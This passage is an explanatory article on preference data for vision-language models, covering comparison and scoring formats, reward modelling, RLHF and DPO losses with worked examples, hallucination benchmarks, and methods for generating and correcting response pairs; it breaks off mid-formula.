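# Preference data for vision-language models: how comparisons, scores and critiques are built and what they improve

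## What preference data is and how a model learns from it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about whatever is in front of a camera. Preference data consists of judgements about which of two answers to the same question is better, how good each answer is, or what is wrong with it. Developers use it late in training, when the model can already discuss images but some of its answers are still much worse than others.

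Developers use most of this data to make models more helpful, safer or more faithful, meaning that their answers agree with the image. They seldom use it to widen a model's modality coverage, the range of input types (photographs, documents, video, audio) it can process. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assigns that task to pre-training, an earlier stage in which captioned images or transcribed speech are used to connect each type of input to the language model. The survey also lists preference methods for video and audio, so this is only a tendency.

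### What imitation teaches

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors, a language model that generates text, and a connection that lets the language model use those vectors. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built one of the simplest versions, LLaVA, by joining an existing encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix, which converts each image vector to the size of a word vector. The language model then processes the image vectors as if they were extra words in the prompt. Several early preference experiments started from LLaVA.

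They trained it in two stages. In the first they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix, on about 595,000 captioned images. In the second they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 example conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions. This second stage is supervised fine-tuning: training a model to reproduce example answers. Write $x$ for the image and prompt together, $y$ for the example answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. Training minimises

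$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training recipes now use higher-resolution images and larger data mixtures than they did in 2023, but *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same loss for this stage.

Every term in that sum is for a token in an example answer. Suppose the model would generate "four cups" for a photo of three cups. That answer is not in the training set, so the loss has no term for it. Making the good answer more probable lowers the total probability of all other answers, but it does not target the bad ones. A wrong answer that shares nearly all its words with the right one can easily become more probable too.

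Two papers offer explanations for hallucination, which means making statements that the image does not support. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to a lack of positive and negative feedback, without which a model has trouble learning the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable descriptions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds that whoever writes an example answer does not know what the model can make out in the image. If the example names a detail that the encoder missed, the model learns to guess at such details. For LLaVA, a text-only GPT-4 wrote the example answers from captions and object coordinates, without seeing the image.

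The guesses are often common objects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) counted the objects that four 2023 models invented when describing photos from COCO, a standard collection of images with labelled objects. Roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in the collection.

Removing bad examples from the imitation data made little difference when Sun and colleagues tried it. They used an automatic scorer to discard 30, 50 or 70 per cent of LLaVA's training data and retrained on the rest. The retrained models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on a general conversation test, against 81.0 for ordinary LLaVA, and their hallucination scores hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suspected that the lack of negative feedback was the reason, but acknowledged that their scorer may have been too weak to filter well, so the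 experiment doesn't settle whether filtering can work. Adding human-annotated questions and captions did help, raising LLaVA's score on a test of invented objects from 76.0 to 82.7 without any preference data. Imitation can therefore reduce hallucination, but it doesn't train directly on the model's own mistakes, as preference data can.

### One photograph in five formats

Suppose a photo shows three cups beside a closed laptop, and the prompt is "Describe the image." Answer A is "Three cups stand beside a closed laptop." Answer B is "Four cups stand beside an open laptop." A is accurate, and B contains two hallucinations. A ranking needs a further answer, so answer C is "Three cups stand beside an open laptop."

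| Format | What the judge does | What the record stores, besides image and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Picks the better answer | A, B, and a mark that A won |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | A, B, C, and the order A, C, B |
| Score per criterion | Rates each answer on each criterion | A with faithfulness 5, helpfulness 4; B with faithfulness 1, helpfulness 2 |
| Corrected text | Rewrites the wrong parts | B, the corrected version, and the places changed ("four" to "three", "open" to "closed") |
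| Critique | Writes down what is right or wrong | B, and "There are three cups, not four, and the laptop is closed." |

The basic unit of preference data is a pair of responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Each of Sun and colleagues' records contains only the image, the prompt, the two responses and the index of the preferred one. Their crowdworkers had to pick the response with fewer hallucinations, and could pick the more helpful one only if the two tied. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice, so it would look the same if a worker had chosen the response for its style.

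A ranking provides more comparisons than a single pair does. Three ranked answers give three pairs, and $K$ answers give $K(K-1)/2$. Here the extra answer is useful because a model can learn from the pair C over B that one mistake is better than two.

Scores also record how far apart answers are. Answer A might beat B by four points and C by two. Scales vary between projects. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, found some that run from 1 to 5 and others from 1 to 100. In VLFeedback, one of the larger scored collections, GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of 2023, graded answers from a pool of 12 models. Scores can be compared to make pairs, but this loses the distances unless the record also keeps the scores. The notation in the 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues keeps them, listing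 a winning answer, a losing answer and a score for each.

In the RLHF-V project, Yu and colleagues built preference data from corrected text. Annotators took a model's answer and rewrote only the hallucinated segments. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41 per cent of the corrections, positions for 20 per cent and numbers for 17 per cent.

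Their argument for this format also applies to all the others. They divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts: the behaviour people prefer, superficial habits that happen to go with it in the data, and random variation in wording. Training does not separate these parts. If the chosen answer were "A trio of mugs sits by a shut notebook computer", the model might learn to be accurate, or it might learn to write "mugs". Correcting B in place changes only two words, both of them about the image.

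Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, distinguish between datasets whose preferences come from ranking answers and those whose preferences are constructed. Corrected text belongs to the second group, because the annotator writes the second answer to improve on the first and nobody compares the two. Critiques can also be used to construct pairs. For NLF, a dataset of 63,000 pairs, a GPT-4 model critiqued another model's answers, which were then revised. A critique alone doesn't provide a chosen and a rejected answer, so it needs either a revised answer or a judge that reads it before giving a score.

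All five formats can be converted into pairs, though the amount of extra work and lost information varies by format. A model can learn from pairs in two standard ways.

### Learning a score

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score an answer, given the image and prompt. Sun and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned vision-language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number where the next word would have been. The labels contain no such numbers, only winners, so something has to connect the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$,

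$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded winners become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the accurate description, A, a score of 1.5 and the faulty one 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the implied probability that A wins is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. The gradient with respect to the score difference would also be larger, because its magnitude equals the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome, which is 0.77 when the order is wrong and 0.23 when it is right.

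Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.5 and 10.3, but the difference is still 1.2, so the probability and loss do not change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general version in *Direct Preference Optimization*: two scoring functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences. A score of 1.5 for the answer about the cups and 2.0 for one about a street scene therefore does not show that the second answer is better, because the labels never compared them. Using the scores to pick the best of several answers to one prompt makes sense, but keeping all answers that score above 1 across a dataset makes much less sense unless something besides the pairs has put the scores on a common scale.

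### Training against the score

The model that developers want to improve is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. LLaVA-RLHF (Sun et al.) was the first vision-language model trained this way from human feedback.

Scores alone are a poor target. A reward model is reliable on answers like those it has seen, and a policy that chases the score will drift towards answers it has not. The standard remedy is a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a penalty for moving away from it:

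$$\max_{\theta} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence on the right is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. If description A is about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces the answer's reward from 1.5 to 1.3.

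How strong a leash is that? The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. For the cups, the gap of 1.2 points multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{12}$, about 160,000, when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 1 it multiplies them by 3.3. A small $\beta$ thus turns a modest lead into near-certainty, which is fine if the reward model is right about the cups and bad if it merely likes long answers.

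### Skipping the score

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for text-only models, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula just given and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and B, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels, exactly as the 10 did. Putting the trainable policy in place of the ideal one leaves a loss with nothing in it but probabilities that two models can report:

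$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive when the answer $y$ is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative when it is less probable.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the accurate description, A, and −3 for the faulty one, B. A is then 7.4 times as probable as before, and B about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.47. Unlike the loss in supervised fine-tuning, this loss includes the bad answer, and training makes that answer less probable. The updates are weighted most heavily towards pairs that the policy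 still has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the margin, though. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give 0.5, so a policy that has made both descriptions less probable can get the same loss as one that has made the good one more probable. Variants of DPO for vision-language models address this and other weaknesses.

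Reinforcement learning requires fresh answers throughout training and several large models running at once, while DPO needs a file of pairs, the policy and the reference model. The file stays fixed as the policy changes, and its answers often came from other models, so training may correct mistakes that this policy would not make. Amirloo and colleagues count that mismatch as a disadvantage of DPO's whole family of methods. Nguyen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can do without preference data where a rule can supply the reward. By 2026 that was a common way to train models to reason about images. A program can check the answer to "How many cups are there?" but not the response to "Describe the image", so preference labels are still the natural source of reward for descriptions.

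### The tests

Six measures come up again and again in this literature.

- CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, is the share of objects mentioned in captions that are absent from the image or, in its second form, the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.
- Object HalBench, in the version that Yu and colleagues used for RLHF-V, makes the same kind of check on detailed descriptions drawn out by eight different prompts, and reports the percentage of responses with a hallucination and the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated.
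- POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, half of them about absent objects chosen at random, for being common, or for often appearing alongside what is there.
- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types, among them counting, attributes and spatial relations, and GPT-4 grades each response against a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains.
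- MME, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, is a general test with 14 subtasks, from counting and colour to translation and code, and puts two questions to the model about each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no.
- LLaVA-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, tests conversation, description and reasoning, in one version with 90 questions on 30 COCO images and in another with 60 questions on 24 more varied ones; GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10, as *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) explains, and the result is a percentage of what text-only GPT-4's own answers receive.

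Lower scores are better on CHAIR and Object HalBench, and higher scores are better on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores can exceed 100, and Sun and colleagues' model scored above 100 on the reasoning questions.

Researchers still use these tests, though they are old for the field. In May 2026, *Not Blind but Silenced* reported CHAIR with the 2018 formulas, and *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* used MME. CHAIR results from different prompts are not comparable. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same images, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues themselves point out that a short or evasive answer can do well on MMHal-Bench, and they advise running LLaVA-Bench alongside it.

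CHAIR and Object HalBench give the accurate and faulty descriptions of the cups and laptop the same perfect score, because they check only whether the objects mentioned are in the photo. A model that wrongly sees four cups would still correctly answer a POPE question about whether there is a cup. MME's counting questions could expose that mistake. MMHal-Bench could catch both mistakes, since it has questions on counting and attributes and also includes tasks to describe the whole image. LLaVA-Bench includes description tasks too, so either mistake could lower an answer's rating, but the rating is for general quality and doesn't show which mistake the model made.

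## Choosing what the labels should reward

A preference pair doesn't record why an answer won, so what a model can learn from it depends on what the labellers had to look for. Two early projects gave their labellers different instructions. Sun and colleagues (2023) wrote theirs for the crowdworkers who compared answers for LLaVA-RLHF, and Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote theirs for GPT-4V in *VLFeedback*. Both sets of instructions cover helpfulness and faithfulness, but they lead to different winners for some pairs.

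### Two sets of instructions

The crowdworkers judged hallucinations first and used helpfulness only to break ties. Sun and colleagues called the first criterion honesty. It is broader than faithfulness because their definition of a hallucination includes statements that real-world knowledge doesn't support, and because an honest answer must also admit uncertainty. One of their examples is a question about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, in a photo where nobody is riding it. Two models without preference training answered "a woman" and "a man". LLaVA-RLHF did better by answering that the image did not provide enough information, but it went on to speculate about a rider who isn't there. Harm comes up only in the condition that the assistant should be as helpful as it can without doing harm.

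Li and colleagues had GPT-4V rate every answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria: helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. For helpfulness, 1 means the answer is irrelevant to the request and 5 means it adds valuable insight. For visual faithfulness, 1 means the answer is significantly inaccurate, 3 allows "subtle inaccuracies", and 5 means it accurately reflects the image. Ethical considerations cover safety, privacy, fairness and harmfulness. They then averaged the three scores, labelled the answer with the higher average as the chosen one, and discarded ties.

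In practice, the helpfulness and faithfulness scores overlap, though inconsistently. GPT-4V gave an answer about a wall clock 5 for helpfulness and 1 for faithfulness. But it gave a short answer 1 for helpfulness because the answer mentioned a calf that GPT-4V did not detect in the photo. That mistake lowered both scores, so it counted twice in the average. Li and colleagues noticed this inconsistency and also found that the two scores had very similar distributions across the dataset.

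The ethics score hardly varies. Eleven of the 12 models in the pool averaged above 4 on it, while their helpfulness averages ranged from 1.52 to 4.54. Only 2,127 of the 82,385 prompts were attempts to provoke unsafe answers, and most of the others gave a model little opportunity to do harm. When two answers both get 5 for ethics, the score doesn't affect which one wins. Helpfulness and faithfulness must therefore have determined the winner in most pairs, and training on the whole dataset did not significantly change results on safety tests.

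### Turning several scores into one winner

Suppose a user sends the photo of three cups beside a closed laptop and asks, "Is this desk ready for a meeting of three?" Answer A is "Yes, there is a cup for each person and the laptop is already open." Answer B is "There are three cups and a closed laptop on the desk." A answers the question but wrongly says the laptop is open, while B is accurate but doesn't say whether the desk is ready. A judge might give A 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness, B 3 for helpfulness and 5 for faithfulness, and both answers 5 for ethics.

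Both answers average 4.33, so Li and colleagues' procedure discards the pair, while the honesty-first rule chooses B. If the judge were a little more lenient about the laptop and gave A a 4 for faithfulness, A's average would rise to 4.67 and Li and colleagues' procedure would choose A. The honesty-first rule would still choose B, so models trained under the two rules would learn opposite preferences from the same pair.

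Both rules are versions of a weighted sum in which faithfulness has a weight of $w$ and the other criteria each have a weight of 1. Plain averaging is the case where $w = 1$. Any weight above 8 is in effect the honesty-first rule, because helpfulness and ethics together can differ by at most eight points, so the more faithful answer always wins and the other scores matter only when faithfulness is tied. With the original scores, A gets $10 + 3w$ and B gets $8 + 5w$, so B wins whenever $w$ is above 1. With the more lenient score for A, B wins only when $w$ is above 2.

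The honesty-first rule gives honesty a very high weight, so it favours answers that make few specific claims. For example, "There are some things on a desk" contains no hallucination, so it would beat a full and useful description with one wrong detail.

Another problem with averaging is that it removes pairs in which one answer's lead in helpfulness exactly offsets the other's lead in faithfulness, even though these pairs call for a decision about the trade-off. Ties were probably common, because four answers to each prompt would make about 494,000 pairs and VLFeedback has 399,400. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best way to combine the criteria.

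The honesty-first rule applies to the labels, but the reward model doesn't fully preserve it. Sun and colleagues trained a single reward model on all the choices, whether hallucinations or helpfulness had decided them, so its one score has to reflect both. They considered building a separate honesty model that would take priority, but left it for later work.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines a priority rule for essential items with a weighted sum over all items. In its method, rDPO, AI models write a checklist for each image and prompt. Each item is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge model gives an answer no credit, half credit or full credit on each item, and the answer's score is the weighted sum of these credits. A chosen answer may not fail any essential item and may get half credit on at most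 one. A rejected answer must fail at least one essential item or get half credit on at least two. The two answers' scores must also differ by a minimum margin.

For the cups, the essential items might be "there are three cups" and "the laptop is closed", each with weight 3, plus an additional item for the cups' position with weight 1. An accurate description scores 7, one that says the laptop is open scores 4, and one that also says there are four cups scores 1. The accurate description can be paired with either of the others. The other two can't be paired with each other, even though their scores also differ by three, because the better one fails an essential item. This rule keeps serious mistakes out of the chosen answers, but a model trained this way never learns that one mistake is better than two.

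Yu and colleagues compared this checklist with a filter that checked only whether the final answer was correct, using the same starting model and answers sampled from it. The model's average on three tests of diagrams, charts and reasoning was 81.14 at the start. It fell to 75.82 after preference training with the simpler filter and rose to 82.69 after training with the checklist. A model can read an image carelessly and still reach the correct answer, and a filter that checks only the answer will reward that too.

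### Finer criteria

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement further, into 21 criteria for a reward model called VL-MDR. The criteria fall into seven groups and range from object counting to privacy. Three AI judges tagged each prompt with its three most relevant criteria and compared the two answers on each criterion and overall. Chen and colleagues discarded pairs on which the judges disagreed with one another or with the original label, which left about 321,000 pairs from seven earlier collections, including VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

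Object location accounts for 16.7 per cent of the tags, attributes of single objects for 15.1 per cent and common-sense reasoning for 13.3 per cent. The three safety criteria together make up 9.9 per cent. Helpfulness is not one of the 21 criteria, so only the overall judgement can capture it. Most of the criteria describe specific ways an answer can be right or wrong about an image, and none is about processing a new type of input.

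The judgements on individual criteria often differed from the overall one. Before filtering, all three criteria agreed with the overall winner in 64.3 per cent of pairs. In the rest, at least one criterion was tied or favoured the other answer, which a pair labelled only with an overall winner would not record.

VL-MDR uses the image and prompt to select three criteria and give each a weight $\alpha_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. It then gives the answer a score $s_k$ on each criterion and combines them:

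$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k).$$

Suppose an answer gets the number of cups wrong but everything else right, so that $\sigma(s_k)$ is 0.1 for counting and 0.9 for location and for attributes. If the user asked how many cups there are, the weights might be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reward would be 0.42. If the user asked where things are on the desk, weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would give 0.74. The mistake therefore lowers the reward more when it bears on the question, whereas fixed weights would give the same reward in both cases.

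Chen and colleagues tested what the extra criteria contributed by training several versions on the same 200,000 pairs and measuring how often each picked the right answer on VL-RewardBench, a test for reward models. A version with a single score was right 64.55 per cent of the time, one with seven broad criteria 67.12 per cent, and the full model, with 21 scores and labels for which answer won on each criterion, 70.81 per cent. Without those labels, the version with 21 scores reached 68.72 per cent. It kept about two thirds of the full model's improvement over the single score, so a project with a small budget could reasonably go without the labels.

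Another option is to store the criterion with each pair instead of settling the trade-off in advance. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with criteria written in ordinary language. In the meeting example, A would win under "prefer the answer that deals with my question" and B under "prefer the answer that describes the desk accurately", and both labels could go into the dataset. The reward model takes the criterion as input along with the prompt, so its user can change the criterion later. However, free wording is harder to control than a fixed scale. When annotators wrote criteria for the test set, Jin and colleagues discarded 23 per cent of the examples because the criteria were invalid and another 15 per cent because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

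### Why the labels reward answers rather than new inputs

All these criteria concern the quality of answers to inputs the model can already process. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the general claim that preference data "does not primarily expand modality coverage" but improves qualities such as helpfulness, faithfulness and safety. This is partly because the best policy under the KL penalty only reweights the reference model's answers, each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

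Suppose the reference model describes the cups correctly 2 per cent of the time and makes one particular mistake 60 per cent of the time, so the mistake is 30 times as likely. If the correct description's reward is 0.5 higher than the mistake's and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies its odds relative to the mistake by $e^5$, about 148, which makes it roughly five times as likely as the mistake. Preference training can therefore turn a rare good answer into the usual one. But no reward can raise the probability of an answer to which the reference model assigns zero, because training only multiplies the reference model's probabilities.

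This barrier is weaker than it looks, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small. In the formula, an answer with odds of 1 to $10^{20}$ needs a reward lead of only 4.6 to become equally likely. Reinforcement learning would practically never reach that answer, since the policy would have to generate it before receiving a reward. DPO doesn't require the policy to generate the answers it trains on, so its pairs can include answers from a much stronger model. The chosen answers then serve partly as examples to imitate.

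The formula also limits a model's answers, whereas adding a modality changes its inputs. A model that can't process sound can still produce the sentence "A dog is barking", but it gives that sentence the same probability for every recording. According to the formula, a reward that depended on the recording would be enough to make the model favour the sentence for dogs and not for telephones. The actual network can't do this, because it receives no information from the recording. At best, preference training would teach it to name the most common sound in the data.

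Developers therefore have to add a pathway for sound and train it, normally during pre-training. An and colleagues report that AnyGPT's developers added 1,024 speech tokens and 8,192 music tokens to the 2024 model's vocabulary and trained their representations during pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's perception. CogVLM's developers kept its image encoder frozen until supervised fine-tuning, then trained it at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

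Preference labels could in principle train such a route too, but they are an inefficient way to teach a model to hear because they carry little information. A transcript provides a target for every word, while a label on a pair only indicates which of two answers won, which is at most one bit.

Once a vision-language model can use information from its image encoder, preference training can improve that information. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, trained copies of the same vision-language models on 20,000 examples with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, updating every parameter, including the image encoder's. With one of the encoders, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on reading charts and text in images, but only about 0.3 points higher on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. They then tested the encoders separately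 at classifying photographs. One encoder from a DPO-trained model was 1.83 points more accurate than its counterpart from supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison was not entirely even, since DPO also used the rejected answers and supervised fine-tuning did not. Still, the result suggests that preference data can improve how well a model perceives images, not only how it phrases its answers. The encoders in these experiments had already learned to process images, so the training improved an existing ability rather than adding a new type of input.

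### Preference data for video and sound

The largest apparent exception is *Align Anything*, for which Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 200,000 human preferences across text, images, video and audio, covering both models that answer questions about these media and models that generate them. The dataset covers a wide range, but its stated aim is better instruction-following. Three criteria apply to every modality: whether the response does what the prompt asked, whether it obeys logical and physical rules, and how much information it gives. Other criteria are specific to one modality, such as natural motion in video.

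People agreed less once the task went beyond text. Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of responses for each type of task. Agreement was 73.2 per cent for text alone, 62.5 per cent for questions about images, 62.1 per cent for video and 61.8 per cent for audio. The last three are too close to rank, since their reported margins are about 6 to 7 points. When the annotation also included a written critique of each response and suggestions for improving it, agreement rose to 70.5 per cent for images, 67.2 per cent for video and 68.6 per cent for audio, but hardly changed for text.

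Ji and colleagues also used the feedback to make training pairs. They trained a model to write critiques, had the original model revise its answers in response, and marked each revision as preferred over its original. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the score of a video model, Qwen2-VL, from 3.01 to 3.29 and that of an audio model, Qwen2-Audio, from 6.61 to 6.71. Ordinary pairs raised the scores only to 3.03 and 6.64. Both models could already process their respective inputs, and each modality had to be tested separately because no openly available model handled them all. Align-Anything therefore improves instruction-following within each modality but does not give any of its models a new type of input.

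Smaller collections also aim to reward forms of faithfulness. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025), the chosen answer is the one that better matches what happens at the relevant time in a video. *VistaDPO* (2025) adds labels for place as well as time, to counter language models' tendency to answer confidently based on mistaken perceptions of a video.

For sound, *OmniDPO* (2025) describes 9,141 pairs on 1,076 videos. For some pairs, the researchers had a model answer with the video and a text version of its soundtrack, then again without that text, and used the first answer as the chosen one. Training on these pairs teaches a model to use the soundtrack instead of guessing from the pictures, but the model must already be able to process audio. By August 2026, preference data also covered generated video with sound. *VA-Judger* (2026) presents a reward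 model that judges visual quality, audio quality, agreement with the prompt and whether picture and sound fit together. Its developers used it to improve LTX-2, which already generated both video and audio.

Reward models need preference data from the modality they judge. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that most openly available models chose the better of two answers about a video less than 55 per cent of the time. They conclude that preferences about text and images do not transfer to video, but this is slightly too strong, because one reward model for images reached 58.9 per cent. Their own model reached 63.8 per cent after training on 35,000 video pairs and 210,000 image pairs. It learned to judge answers about video, but the model they started from could already take video as input, and they kept the vision encoder frozen.

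Such data is still scarce for sound. Jin and colleagues set out to correct "modality imbalance", their term for the concentration of reward models on text and images, and their test set includes audio and 3D objects. But they had to rely mostly on preferences that others had already collected, and their 317,000 training pairs cover only text, questions about images, and the generation of images and video.

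*TEMPLE* (2025) comes closest to being an exception. It moves preference training ahead of supervised fine-tuning to teach a video model how events follow one another before the model learns to follow instructions. This is closer to teaching perception than to refining answers, and it shows that the usual order of training stages is a convention. But the model can already take in video frames, and it learns from the preference pairs how to relate those frames in time.

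## Producing the responses to be compared

A model can learn only from the differences between the two answers in a preference pair, whatever criteria the judge applies. Developers can either sample several answers and have a judge rank them, or construct one answer from the other by correcting mistakes or adding them.

The three-part split that Yu and colleagues proposed for RLHF-V helps to compare these methods. They write the difference between the two answers as

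$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n,$$

where $Y_p$ is the preferred behaviour, $Y_s$ the superficial habits, or shallow bias, and $Y_n$ the random wording. The two unwanted parts do different kinds of damage. Random wording favours neither side, so it averages out over many pairs and its cost is a need for more data. Shallow bias favours the same side in pair after pair, so more data only teaches it more thoroughly. A good method should remove the bias first, and then as much of the noise as it can.

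### Sampling many models

According to Amirloo and colleagues, GPT-4V generated about 37 per cent of the answers in VLFeedback, the LLaVA 1.5 models generated about 35 per cent, and the rest of the 12-model pool generated the others. Such a mixture makes it easy to find pairs in which one answer is much better. But if GPT-4V's answers are usually preferred, the policy may learn their typical length, layout and phrasing instead of learning to describe the image accurately.

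*Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) automated the whole process, including making the pictures. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of scenes, an image generator produced four pictures for each, and a reward model picked the best picture. Several openly available models then answered a question about it. A second reward model scored the answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

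In one pair from Wijaya and colleagues, about a vase whose glaze resembles ocean waves, the two answers make much the same claims and the rejected one mainly repeats itself. A model could learn to write better from that pair, but would learn little about being faithful to the image. Still, training on about 9,000 pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 51 to 25 per cent. Some of that drop may be due to style, since they describe the preferred answers as more concise, and short answers can do well on that test.

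Amirloo and colleagues tested the effect of removing differences in style between chosen and rejected answers. They took 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the chosen one into which GPT-4 had written hallucinations. They then trained LLaVA 1.6 7B on each version. Compared with the original pairs, the altered pairs raised the model's scores on LLaVA-Bench (from 83.1 to 86.7) and on a variant of MMHal-Bench whose judge sees the image (from 3.00 to 3.33). They lowered its POPE score slightly (from 86.3 to 85.6) and caused a larger drop on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning (from 43.2 to 38.0).

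### Sampling one model repeatedly

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the differences between models by sampling every answer from a single model. They gave it the same image and prompt several times, with the same sampling settings but a different random seed. All the answers therefore come from one probability distribution, so neither side of a pair has a style of its own before the judging starts. One answer might be "Three cups stand beside a closed laptop" and another "Next to a closed laptop are four cups". The word order differs, but over many pairs neither order should be more common among the chosen answers.

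Judging the responses can reintroduce a bias. In RLAIF-V, a labelling model checks each answer claim by claim, and the answer with fewer rejected claims is preferred, which favours short answers. To counter this, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average difference in length was less than one word.

LLaVA 1.5 7B was trained in four rounds of 4,000 prompts each, with fresh answers sampled from the latest version of the model every round. The share of its responses with a hallucination fell from 54.5 to 10.5 per cent on Object HalBench, and from 67.1 to 44.5 per cent when people checked a broader set of answers.

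This method can correct only mistakes that vary between samples. If every sample says the laptop is open when it is closed, no pair will correct that mistake. A chosen answer may also contain mistakes, because an answer with one wrong claim beats an answer with two. Amirloo and colleagues point out that repeated sampling does not necessarily produce answers that differ only slightly, so the pairs still contain much of the random variation in wording.

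### Correcting mistakes by hand

For RLHF-V, annotators corrected errors directly in the answers that a model called Muffin gave to about 1,400 prompts. This spared them from deciding whether a long answer with a wrong colour was better than another with a wrong number, a choice on which annotators often disagree. Their corrections also provide the right answer, which a ranking can't do if, for example, both answers misread a clock.

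Ordinary DPO does not make full use of such pairs. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and only a few of those tokens belong to corrections. Words before the first correction cancel out, since they have the same probability in both answers. Words after it do not, because they follow different text, so they add noise to the comparison. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the corrected segments more weight. With $y_u$ for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, they replaced the usual log-probability of an answer with

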